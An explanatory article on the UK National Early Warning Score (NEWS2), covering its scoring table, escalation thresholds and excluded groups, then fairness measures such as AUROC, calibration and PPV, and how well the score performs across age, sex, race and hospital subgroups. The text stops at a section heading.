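# Early warning scores across patient subgroups: does NEWS predict deterioration equally well for everyone?

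## What is NEWS, and what does a hospital do with it?

An early warning score is a single number that hospital staff work out from a patient's vital signs, such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure, so that they notice early when the patient is getting worse. Most hospitals in the United Kingdom use the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, launched it in 2012 and revised it in December 2017 as NEWS2. A nurse takes six measurements, gives each 0 to 3 points according to how far it lies from a normal range, and adds up the points, with 2 more if the patient needs extra oxygen. The total determines how often staff repeat the measurements, who comes to the bedside and how quickly.

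Many patients who collapse on a ward have had abnormal vital signs for hours, such as faster breathing, a rising pulse, falling blood pressure or confusion. Each change may be small, and staff on different shifts may record them without anyone putting them together. An early warning score adds up these changes and ties the total to a fixed response, so a junior nurse at night does not have to argue for calling a doctor. Surveys suggest that poor clinical monitoring plays a part in about a third of potentially preventable deaths in the UK, according to the Royal College of Physicians' report on the revised score, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Researchers who test such scores usually define deterioration as death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours of a set of measurements.

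### From local charts to a national one

Hospitals began to draw up charts of this kind in the 1990s, and Morgan, Williams and Wright published an early example in 1997. Others adapted existing charts by changing the measurements, weights and layout, often without testing the result. By the time the College's development group began work in 2008, researchers had compared 33 scoring systems that add up points. The same patient could score high in one hospital and low in another, and nurses who moved to a new hospital, or sometimes just a new ward, had to learn a new chart.

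In 2007 the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, recommended that hospitals routinely track six vital signs in acutely ill adults and respond in graded steps. A College task force went further that year, finding no justification for keeping several different scores. The development group adopted NICE's six measurements, then reviewed and adjusted the weights in existing scores, partly from data and partly from its members' clinical opinion. Bryan Williams, who chaired the group, later wrote that developing the score was fairly simple compared with persuading hospitals to give up their own.

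Members of the group then tested NEWS on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 acute medical admissions to one UK hospital. It ranked patients by their risk of cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care admission or death within 24 hours better than any of the 33 older systems, and it produced the fewest alerts for each such event. However, the Royal College of Physicians describes the same admissions database as the source for both developing and evaluating the score, so the test was not independent. Other teams have since tested NEWS in settings including Scottish ambulances and emergency departments in Amsterdam and Norway, and also found that higher scores went with worse outcomes.

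The 2017 revision kept the basic design but added new confusion as a sign worth 3 points. It also added a second oxygen scale for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, a breathing failure with raised carbon dioxide in which too much oxygen can be harmful.

### How the points add up

The full NEWS2 scoring table runs from abnormally low values on the left to abnormally high ones on the right. SpO2 is blood oxygen saturation measured by a pulse oximeter, usually a finger clip.

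| Measurement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| SpO2 on Scale 1 (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| SpO2 on Scale 2 (%) | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or higher if breathing air | 93–94 with extra oxygen | 95–96 with extra oxygen | ≥97 with extra oxygen |
| Extra oxygen given? | | Yes | | No | | | |
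| Pulse (per minute) | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | New confusion, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or lower | | 35.1 to 36.0 | 36.1 to 38.0 | 38.1 to 39.0 | 39.1 or higher | |

Staff use only one of the two oxygen scales for each patient. Scale 1 is the standard. Staff use Scale 2 only when a blood gas test has confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure and a competent clinician has decided to use it. The six measurements add up to 18 points at most and extra oxygen adds 2, so the score ranges from 0 to 20.

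NEWS scores low and high readings differently. Low systolic blood pressure starts to score at 110, but high pressure doesn't score until 220, because a low or falling pressure matters more in acute illness. A temperature of 35.0°C earns more points than one of 39.5°C.

Take a patient who breathes 22 times a minute, has an SpO2 of 90% on air, a systolic pressure of 118, a pulse of 96 and a temperature of 37.0°C, and is alert. On the standard oxygen scale the breathing rate scores 2, the SpO2 scores 3, breathing air scores 0, the blood pressure 0, the pulse 1, consciousness 0 and temperature 0:

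2 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6

If the nurse now gives oxygen and the SpO2 rises to 95%, the saturation scores 1 instead of 3, but the oxygen adds 2, so the total is still 6. The score therefore still reflects the patient's need for oxygen after the saturation has improved. A patient with normal breathing, oxygen saturation and blood pressure who is newly confused (3), with a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1), also scores 6. Both patients get the same response, although they probably have different illnesses.

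### What each total sets off

The College ties each band of the score to a minimum frequency of measurement and to a type of responder.

| Score | Repeat measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 in any single measurement | At least hourly | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, who review the patient and decide whether to escalate |
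| 5–6 | At least hourly | Urgent assessment by a clinician or team competent in the care of acutely ill patients |
| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, including advanced airway management; staff consider a move to high-dependency or intensive care |

The patient with 6 points therefore needs an urgent review and at least hourly measurements. The low SpO2 scored 3, which alone would have prompted a review, but the total of 6 requires a stronger response.

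The main thresholds in NEWS are totals of 5 and 7. If they are set too low, staff get so many alerts that they stop attending to them, and if they are set too high, help comes late. The College faced the same trade-off over a score of 3 on a single measurement, which counted as much as a total of 5 in the 2012 version. A later analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care for every single 3 would raise the workload by 40%, compared with a trigger of 5, and would detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. The College lowered the status of a single 3 in 2017.

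It is less clear how much work the threshold of 5 creates. The Royal College of Physicians estimates that about 5% of patients in a typical acute medical admissions area will score 5 or more. It also estimates that about 20% of observation sets in a typical large hospital will do so. These estimates use different units and settings, so a hospital planning its night rota would do better to count its own scores of 5 or more.

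Hospitals decide which team answers which alert. They may not change the points, and a hospital that does can no longer call the result NEWS. If staff are concerned about a patient, the patient should get an urgent review whatever the score. A clinician who decides not to act on a high score should record the reason in the notes. For a patient at the end of life, the team can agree with the patient or family to stop scoring.

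The NEWS chart does not give a probability. A total of 6 does not mean a 6% risk of death, or twice the risk of a total of 3. To attach a risk to a score, researchers have to follow a group of patients and count what happens to them. One study followed 2,003 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 20 Scottish emergency departments. Of those whose first score was 0–4, 5.5% died within 30 days. The share was 11.3% for scores of 5–6, 13.3% for 7–8 and 27.6% for 9 or more. Deaths rose with the score, but only slightly between 5–6 and 7–8, where the prescribed response changes from urgent to emergency. These percentages apply to 30-day deaths among patients who had sepsis on arrival, and a score of 6 may not carry an 11% risk in other patients.

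### Where hospitals have to use it

NEWS spread at first without a mandate. By 2017, surveys suggested that over three-quarters of NHS hospitals had adopted it, Wales had made it standard in its secondary and tertiary hospitals, and Scotland's guideline body had recommended it for all acute hospitals.

England moved to require NEWS2 nationally in 2018. According to the College's *Use RCP early warning score to save patients' lives, NHS trusts urged*, the national incident reporting system received 100 reports in 2017 of patients who died after staff may have missed their deterioration or failed to act on it. On 25 April 2018 a patient safety alert, *Resources to support the safe adoption* (2018), went to all acute hospital and ambulance trusts caring for adults, and NHS England linked the adoption of NEWS2 to a payment indicator. The Royal College of General Practitioners describes this,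 in its guidance *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration*, as a recommendation for ambulance and hospital services that took effect in March 2019 and did not bind general practice. Hospitals may read it more strictly. *Critical illness risk assessment tool*, the policy of a Norfolk hospital trust (NNUH), refers to the "mandating" of NEWS2.

Guidelines for particular illnesses also use the score. According to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, a reference page for clinicians, NICE's sepsis guideline now uses NEWS2 thresholds to grade a patient's risk and decide how soon to give antibiotics. The College had planned a formal review for 2022, but its web page *The National Early Warning Score* still lists the 2017 version as the latest.

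### Patients outside the score

The College excludes children under 16 and pregnant women because childhood and pregnancy change both normal vital signs and the body's reaction to illness. It also advises caution in patients with spinal cord injury, whose pulse, temperature and blood pressure can fluctuate for reasons unrelated to a new illness.

In its answers to users' questions, the Royal College of Physicians allows NEWS up to 20 weeks of pregnancy, a less strict limit than the recommendation suggests. After that, staff should use an obstetric score such as the Maternity Early Warning Score.

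For children, hospitals use the Paediatric Early Warning System (PEWS). English hospitals long used their own local versions, as they had for adults, while Northern Ireland has had a single regional score for over a decade, according to the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's *Paediatric Early Warning System (PEWS) updates from the UK nations*. NHS England introduced a national chart for children's wards in November 2023 and said in *New NHS warning system to spot deterioration in children's health faster* (2023) that it was working to extend the system to emergency departments, ambulances and the community.

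The emergency department charts followed in November 2026. Kirby (2026), in *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children*, reported that departments across England would start using them this winter, the first time the national system has covered emergency care. An online training module, which staff should complete before using the charts, is due in December 2026. Baw (2026), in *Open Source Is The ONLY Way You'll Get Digital PEWS Charts Everywhere!*, cites an NHS England timetable that requires hospitals to have local plans by April 2027 and to finish adopting the charts by April 2028. Baw, a GP and software developer, doubts that digital versions can be ready by then.

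These charts differ from NEWS2 in design as well as in their numbers. RCPCH's *UK Paediatric Early Warning Systems (PEWS)* describes four emergency charts, for children of 0–11 months, 1–4 years, 5–12 years, and 13 years up to 18, each with its own normal ranges. The emergency version does not score blood pressure, partly because anxiety can raise the reading. A parent's concern can justify escalation even when the score is low. The oldest band overlaps with NEWS2, which is used from age 16.

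### One chart for every other adult

Children thus have four sets of normal ranges as they grow up, while adults of all ages share one. The developers of NEWS considered dividing adults more finely but decided against it. They accepted that older patients run a higher risk but were not convinced that extra points for age were necessary, since the relation between age and the body's response to illness is complex. They found no evidence that sex, ethnicity or obesity significantly influenced earlier scores, though the Royal College of Physicians cites no study for this. They gave no points for other illnesses because they expected those illnesses to show up in the vital signs, and because many have scores of their own.

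These were reasonable choices for a group whose main aim was a common language across hospitals, and every added factor would have made the chart harder to use at the bedside. But they can make the score misleading for some patients, and the College's own report gives examples. Some healthy people have a systolic pressure below 100, which scores at least 2 points. Physical fitness and beta blockers, a common group of heart drugs, can lower the pulse, so a seriously ill patient taking beta blockers may score 0 for pulse.

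If such differences were scattered at random among patients, they would only make the score a little less precise. But if they cluster by age, sex, race or diagnosis, patients in one group may reach a total of 5 too late and those in another too often, even though the score does well across the hospital's patients as a whole. The 2012 evaluation could not detect this because it pooled all acute medical admissions, and detecting it requires separate outcome data for each group.

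## What would it mean for a score to predict equally well in two groups?

Suppose a hospital knows the NEWS total for every patient in two groups, and whether each patient deteriorated within the next 24 hours. Whether the score predicts equally well in both groups can depend on which measure staff use to compare them. The score may identify the same share of deteriorating patients in both groups, yet lead to eleven times as many unnecessary doctor visits per useful visit in one group as in the other.

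### Five questions about one score

Statisticians have dozens of measures of accuracy. Five of them cover most of what a ward would want to know.

| Measure | The question on the ward | How to work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | One of these two patients will deteriorate and the other won't. Does the one who will have the higher score? | AUROC: the share of all such pairs that the score puts in the right order, with ties counting as half |
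| Calibration | This patient scores 6. How likely is she to deteriorate, and would a 6 mean the same in the other group? | The share of patients who deteriorate at each score, group by group |
| Sensitivity | Of the patients who deteriorated last month, how many had we flagged? | Flagged patients who deteriorated ÷ all who deteriorated |
| Specificity | Of the patients who stayed well, how many did we leave alone? | Unflagged patients who stayed well ÷ all who stayed well |
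| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The alert has just gone off. What is the chance that this patient will deteriorate? | Flagged patients who deteriorated ÷ all flagged patients |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients whose outcomes are already known, but a nurse responding to an alert doesn't yet know whether the patient will deteriorate. PPV estimates how likely that is given the alert, and for that reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider it more relevant to clinical work. Hospitals still need to know sensitivity, because a score with a PPV of 60% may flag only a tenth of the patients who go on to deteriorate.

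Calibration needs some adapting for NEWS, because the chart gives no probability to check against outcomes. A weaker version still makes sense, and it is the one that matters for comparing groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending, counts a score as well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the event, whichever group they belong to.

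A score can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women who were not part of its development. It had a high AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more of the women had cancer than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, because the patients would stay in the same order, but would make the model useless for advising anyone.

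Everyone in one group might score 2 points more on a bedside chart than equally ill patients in other groups, for instance because their blood pressure is naturally low. The order of patients within the group would stay the same, and so would its AUROC. But a score of 5 in that group would carry the same risk as a 3 in other patients, so doctors would make urgent visits to people who don't need them.

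Researchers have mostly tested how well scores rank patients by risk, which is called discrimination. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 articles that developed or tested such scores. Of the 84 that tested a score on new data, 82% assessed discrimination and only 15% assessed calibration. Studies that compare groups also rarely assess calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of fairness in clinical AI, covered roughly 270 studies, of which 9 took calibration into account.

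### The same error rates, a very different alert

Suppose 10% of patients in a high-risk group of 1,000 deteriorate within 24 hours, compared with 1% in a low-risk group of the same size. At the chosen threshold, the score has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% in both groups.

| | High-risk group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 10 |
| Flagged | 70 | 7 |
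| Missed | 30 | 3 |
| Patients who stay well | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 180 | 198 |
| All alerts | 250 | 205 |
| PPV | 70/250 = 28% | 7/205 = 3.4% |
| Risk in patients not flagged | 30/750 = 4.0% | 3/795 = 0.4% |

A patient who is going to deteriorate has the same 70% chance of triggering an alert in either group, but a doctor answering the alerts finds one deteriorating patient for every 3.6 she reviews in the high-risk group and one for every 29 in the low-risk group. In the last row of the table, patients in the high-risk group who trigger no alert have a 4.0% risk of deteriorating, higher than the 3.4% risk among flagged patients in the low-risk group. The hospital therefore sends urgent reviews to some patients who are, on average, slightly safer than others it leaves to routine care.

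None of this comes from a fault in how the score treats either group. It comes from the event rate, as the usual formula for PPV makes plain:

PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

When few patients deteriorate, even a small error rate among the many who stay well can produce more false alerts than true ones. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put the rate of deterioration on general wards at about 2 per 100 patients per day. At that rate, a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a PPV of about two-thirds. If the specificity drops to 96%, the PPV falls to about one-third. They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back positive. The test was almost perfectly sensitive and 99.5% specific, but HIV was so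 rare among young women like her that her chance of infection was only about 4%.

An early warning score can still be useful with a low PPV. In diagnosis a PPV below 50% would usually be unacceptable, as Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out, but here it means only that staff briefly assess a few patients for each one they catch in time. Where the event rate falls to 1%, though, they have to assess dozens for each one.

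### Why unequal event rates force a choice

It is natural to ask whether a better score, or a better threshold, could give both groups the same PPV as well as the same sensitivity and specificity. Chouldechova showed that it can't, except in special cases, and the argument takes a few lines. In a group of N patients, the true alerts number N × event rate × sensitivity. The false alarms number N × (1 − event rate) × (1 − specificity). The number of false alarms for each true alert is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives:

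1 − specificity = [event rate ÷ (1 − event rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

Now suppose that PPV and sensitivity are the same in both groups. Everything on the right is then the same except the first bracket, the odds of deteriorating. If the event rates differ, the specificities must differ as well. The exceptions are equal event rates and a PPV of 100%, at which the score raises no false alarms at all. (A score that never catches anybody also satisfies the equation, to no one's benefit.)

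Equalizing PPV in the example would require a large increase in specificity. For the low-risk group to reach a PPV of 28% with sensitivity still at 70%, its 7 true alerts could come with only 18 false alarms instead of 198, so specificity would have to rise from 80% to 98.2%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would normally lose some of the 7 true alerts as well. A more sensitive score would not help much either, because catching all 10 deteriorating patients with specificity still at 80% would give a PPV of only 10/208, or 4.8%.

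Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores that give a probability instead of an alert. They ask for three things: that the score is calibrated in each group, that patients who have the event get the same average score in both groups, and that patients who don't have it also get the same average score in both. Write e for a group's event rate, x for the average score of those who deteriorate and y for the average score of those who stay well. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the event rate:

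e × x + (1 − e) × y = e

This rearranges to:

y ÷ (1 − x) = e ÷ (1 − e)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the event rates must be the same too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the left side is zero divided by zero and so undefined. The score then predicts perfectly, giving a probability of 1 to everyone who will deteriorate and 0 to everyone who won't. The proof makes no assumption about how the score is produced, so it applies equally to a paper chart, a machine learning model and an experienced nurse's estimate.

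Both results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. The company that sold the score replied that black and white defendants labeled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a large enough difference that both sides' figures could be correct.

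### How far the result reaches

Unequal event rates make some gap unavoidable, but they don't justify every gap a hospital might find. If the score caught 70% of deteriorating patients in one group and 50% in the other at the same specificity, the formula would not require that difference. An analyst can put each group's event rate, sensitivity and specificity into the formula to see how much of a gap in PPV comes from the difference in event rates. In the earlier example, that difference explains the whole gap.

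The result also concerns exact equality, which Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that people who run such systems rarely need. Through analysis and experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that kept false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV close together in both groups, provided that event rates differed only moderately and users would accept a small margin. If the low-risk group in the example had an event rate of 8% instead of 1%, its PPV would be 23%, against 28% in the other group, and many hospitals would accept that difference. Similarly, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximate equality on all three of their conditions requires nearly equal event rates or nearly perfect prediction. Event rates are unlikely to be close enough in a comparison of young surgical patients with very old medical ones, whose risks may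 differ several times over.

Neither proof settles which measure to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Some measures can still match across groups with different event rates, and AUROC is one of them. Two groups can also have the same risk at every score but different PPVs, because PPV averages over everyone above the threshold. For example, the 30-day death rates of the Scottish sepsis patients were 11.3% at scores of 5–6, 13.3% at 7–8 and 27.6% at 9 or more. If those rates applied to an imaginary group in which 80% of flagged patients scored 5–6, 15% scored 7–8 and 5% scored 9 or more, 12% of all flagged patients would die. In a second group with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, the figure would be 18%. The score would be equally well calibrated in both groups,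 but its PPV would be about 50% higher in the second.

So a gap in one measure doesn't by itself show whether anything has gone wrong, or what. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups that differ. Which aspects of performance differ depends on why the groups differ, and three simple cases are useful for thinking about NEWS.

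- The same vital signs carry the same risk in both groups, but one group has more patients with bad vital signs. The best possible model is then calibrated in both, while its sensitivity and specificity differ.
- The patients who deteriorate have similar vital signs in both groups, and so do the patients who stay well, but more people in one group deteriorate. Sensitivity and specificity are then equal for any score based on those signs, and the risk at a given score is not. This is the situation in the example of 10% and 1%.
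- The same vital signs carry a different risk, perhaps because of an illness that the chart doesn't include. No score that ignores the difference can then be calibrated in both groups.

NEWS is far from the best possible model, which complicates the first case. If patients who score 6 are more often breathless in one group and more often newly confused in the other, a 6 may carry different risks in the two groups even though any given set of vital signs carries the same risk in both. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they assume is causing a difference and compare patients who are alike in that respect, for example by reweighting one group to resemble the other. They also warn that comparing the groups can mislead, with or without such an adjustment, if the selection of patients into the dataset is itself skewed, which is a concern for hospital data.

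### Why an AUROC for the whole hospital flatters the score

AUROC doesn't depend on the event rate, but it avoids these difficulties only when an analyst calculates it within one group. If she pools two groups with different risks, the pooled AUROC can be higher than the AUROC in either group.

Suppose two new groups of 1,000 patients have event rates of 20% and 2%, and a score has an AUROC of 0.70 in each. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one patient who deteriorates and one who doesn't, and pooling the groups adds two kinds of pair in which the patients come from different groups. Suppose also that patients who deteriorate in the high-risk group outrank patients who stay well in the low-risk group 90% of the time, and that patients who deteriorate in the low-risk group outrank patients who stay well in the high-risk group 41% of the time. These figures are about what we would expect if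 scores in the high-risk group were one standard deviation higher throughout.

| Patient who deteriorates | Patient who stays well | Pairs | Share in the right order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | High-risk group | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | 70% | 112,000 |
| Low-risk group | Low-risk group | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | 70% | 13,720 |
| High-risk group | Low-risk group | 200 × 980 = 196,000 | 90% | 176,400 |
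| Low-risk group | High-risk group | 20 × 800 = 16,000 | 41% | 6,560 |
| All pairs | | 391,600 | 79% | 308,680 |

The pooled AUROC is 308,680 ÷ 391,600, or about 0.79. Half of all the pairs compare a deteriorating patient from the high-risk group with a well patient from the low-risk group, and those are easy to order. The pairs in which the score does worse than chance make up only 4% of the total, so they hardly affect the result. A crude rule that uses no vital signs, and gives 1 point to every patient in the high-risk group and 0 to everyone else, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.73, which is higher than the real score's AUROC within either group.

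*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) splits a pooled AUROC into these parts within and between groups, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the split in the pair-counting form used in the table. Kallus and Zhou use it to find differences between groups whose own AUROCs look alike. In heart-risk data from the Framingham study, a simple model had an AUROC of 0.768 among women and 0.768 among men. But women who went on to have the event ranked above men who didn't in 73.7% of pairs, while men who had the event ranked above women who didn't in 79.5%.

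A difference of this sort can arise even when the model is accurate. If women in the data had a lower risk, an accurate model would give them lower scores on average, including those who later fell ill. Whatever its cause, the difference makes women who have the event more likely to score below a shared cut-off, and hospitals that use NEWS apply the same cut-offs, 5 and 7, to everyone.

*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one number per group to capture this. It counts every pair that includes at least one member of the group, whichever group the other patient comes from. Wang, Hong and colleagues tried it on an American equation for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, in a test set of 166,088 people. The ordinary AUROCs were 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for non-Hispanic patients,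 while the new measure gave 0.710 and 0.785.

The single number is convenient, but it can also make a score look better than it is. In the worked example it would be 0.85 for the low-risk group and 0.79 for the high-risk group, even though the low-risk group's deteriorating patients are the ones who so often rank below other patients who stay well. The 196,000 easy pairs are again the reason. Wang and colleagues' results for patients with public insurance suggest the same problem. The AUROC was 0.676 within the group and 0.825 on the new measure, while a related statistic that accounts for when the events happened fell from 0.683 to 0.630. For two or three groups, it seems better to look at all the pairings separately.

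Pooling can also hide differences within a subgroup. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts death in intensive care. The model gave false alarms for 28% of survivors whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Splitting these patients by sex and insurance gave rates from 21% to 37% in the four largest groups.

### When a lower AUROC has nothing to do with the score

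Pooling raises AUROC by mixing patients with very different risks, and AUROC is lower in a group whose members are much alike. On a ward where nearly everyone is frail and scores between 3 and 6, patients who deteriorate have similar totals to those who don't, so the score puts fewer pairs in the right order. A whole hospital also includes fit people waiting for minor operations, who are easy to rank below patients who deteriorate. The scoring is the same in both places, so the difference in AUROC comes from the case mix.

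Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, showed by simulation that a change in AUROC can be a misleading guide to whether a model's weights are right for a new group of patients. They built a model on one set of simulated patients and tested it on another set in which the link between the predictor and the outcome was identical, but the patients varied only three-quarters as much. The median AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although the model's weights were still correct. They then made the patients vary 1.5 times as much as the original ones and weakened the true link. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, even though the model's weights were now wrong.

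A recommended benchmark separates the effect of case mix from the effect of wrong weights. The analyst repeatedly simulates outcomes from the model's predicted probabilities for the new patients and calculates the AUROC. The result is the AUROC the model would achieve in these patients if all its predictions were right. In the simulation with less varied patients, the benchmark was 0.88 to 0.89, so case mix accounted for almost all of the drop. In the simulation with the wrong weights, it was 0.96, well above the 0.92 the model achieved.

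In a real example, a model for predicting death within six months of a head injury had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of these studies the AUROC was 0.68 and the benchmark 0.69, so the AUROC was lower than in the original trial mostly because the patients were more alike. In another, the AUROC was 0.64 and the benchmark 0.70, and the model itself fitted those patients badly.

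To apply the method to NEWS, an analyst would first have to assign a probability to each total, such as the share of all the hospital's patients with that total who deteriorated. Without a step like this, a lower AUROC in older patients than in younger ones could mean either that the score reflects older patients' illness less well or that the older patients are more alike.

### Which measure for which use

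NEWS is mainly used to trigger reviews, and the AUROC is of limited help in judging that use because it covers every possible cut-off, while staff act at scores of 5 and 7. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two hypothetical early warning scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at its best PPV, catches 85% of events with one useful alert in nine. The other has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70% of events with one useful alert in three. A hospital short of doctors could reasonably prefer the second score. In real data, Al Noman and colleagues found that one attempt to make their model fairer kept a good AUROC and cut false alarms almost to zero. But its median sensitivity across ethnic groups was only about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods.

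Van Calster and colleagues reject Romero-Brufau and colleagues' claim that the AUROC is misleading when events are rare. They argue that it correctly measures how well a score orders patients by risk, and that the mistake is expecting it to show whether the score is useful. The disagreement matters little for a ward, since both sides want more than the AUROC. The published version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four things as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical usefulness.

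For an alert, then, a hospital should compare the groups' sensitivity at the thresholds it uses, along with the number of alerts or the PPV. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, take a similar view of sepsis warnings and would prioritize the share of cases missed at a fixed alarm rate. They tested their auditing method only on synthetic patients, but they base this priority on the consequences of a late sepsis diagnosis, not on their data.

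How many false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is a medical judgment. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit that includes this judgment. It is the share of patients with a true alert minus the share with a false alarm, after dividing the false-alarm share by the number of false alarms the hospital would accept for each true alert. If a hospital would accept 9, then in the first worked example, with event rates of 10% and 1%, the net benefit is 0.070 − 0.180/9 = 0.050 for the high-risk group and 0.007 − 0.198/9 = −0.015 for the low-risk group. The low-risk group's net benefit is negative, so by the hospital's own standard it would do better to send no alerts for that group at that threshold. The alerts become worthwhile only if the hospital would accept more than 28 false alarms for each true one, and it may well do so,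 since a review takes minutes and a missed cardiac arrest can be fatal.

A critical care nurse who covers several wards and has time for one more visit needs to know which patient is most at risk. The AUROC is the right kind of measure for her because it shows how well a score ranks patients. Since her patients come from every group, she needs to know how often the score puts patients from different groups in the right order, as well as the AUROC within each group.

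Calibration matters most when staff use the score to estimate a patient's risk, for example when they discuss with a family whether the patient is likely to need intensive care. Comparing a group's average predicted risk with its overall rate of deterioration can mislead, because a score may overstate the risk of the sickest patients and understate that of the healthiest, and the two errors can cancel out. The hospital has to check the share of patients who deteriorate at each score in each group, and needs enough events in each group to make those shares stable.

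## Does NEWS work equally well across age, sex and race?

The largest comparison of NEWS across patient groups comes from a study of a rival score. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a machine learning model that uses 97 items from a patient's electronic record, and calculated NEWS for the same patients for comparison. Their main test covered 1,769,461 admissions to 21 hospitals in three American health systems between 2009 and 2023. They defined deterioration as death on a ward, or transfer from a ward to intensive care, within 24 hours of a set of measurements. They used the 2012 version of NEWS because choosing between the two oxygen scales of NEWS2 requires a clinician's judgment at the time.

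Over all admissions NEWS had an AUROC of 0.766, against 0.834 for the new model. The figures for NEWS in each group were:

| Compared by | Group | Admissions | AUROC of NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–33 | 232,353 | 0.770 |
| | 34–48 | 271,904 | 0.758 |
| | 49–64 | 475,033 | 0.755 |
| | 65–78 | 458,470 | 0.758 |
| | 79 and over | 331,701 | 0.776 |
| Sex | Men | 776,164 | 0.761 |
| | Women | 993,297 | 0.775 |
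| Race | American Indian or Alaska Native | 6,468 | 0.746 |
| | White | 1,384,075 | 0.764 |
| | Black | 252,982 | 0.769 |
| | Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 2,496 | 0.772 |
| | Asian | 26,681 | 0.779 |
| | Other or unknown | 96,759 | 0.785 |
| Type of care or illness | Surgery | 539,875 | 0.745 |
| | Heart failure | 306,140 | 0.750 |
| | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 443,263 | 0.757 |
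| | Obstetric | 154,759 | 0.758 |
| | Sepsis | 639,802 | 0.774 |
| | COVID-19 | 49,834 | 0.793 |
| Health system | Third | 930,008 | 0.744 |
| | First | 246,949 | 0.775 |
| | Second | 592,504 | 0.808 |

Most of these differences are small. If each of 1,000 pairs contains one set of measurements taken before a deterioration and one that wasn't, NEWS gives the first set the higher score in about 775 pairs among women and 761 among men. The results for Black and White patients differ by 5 pairs in 1,000.

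Age makes little difference either. The AUROC dips slightly in middle age and is highest in patients of 79 and over, so these figures don't support the worry that NEWS ranks old patients poorly on ordinary wards. Most hospital patients are over 45, and *Early warning score adjusted for age to predict the composite outcome*, which describes a British score with age-specific weights, raises the possibility that scores built on such populations do less well in younger adults. The American AUROC of 0.770 at ages 18–33 gives no sign of this, at least for ranking.

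### Hospitals differ more than age groups, sexes or races

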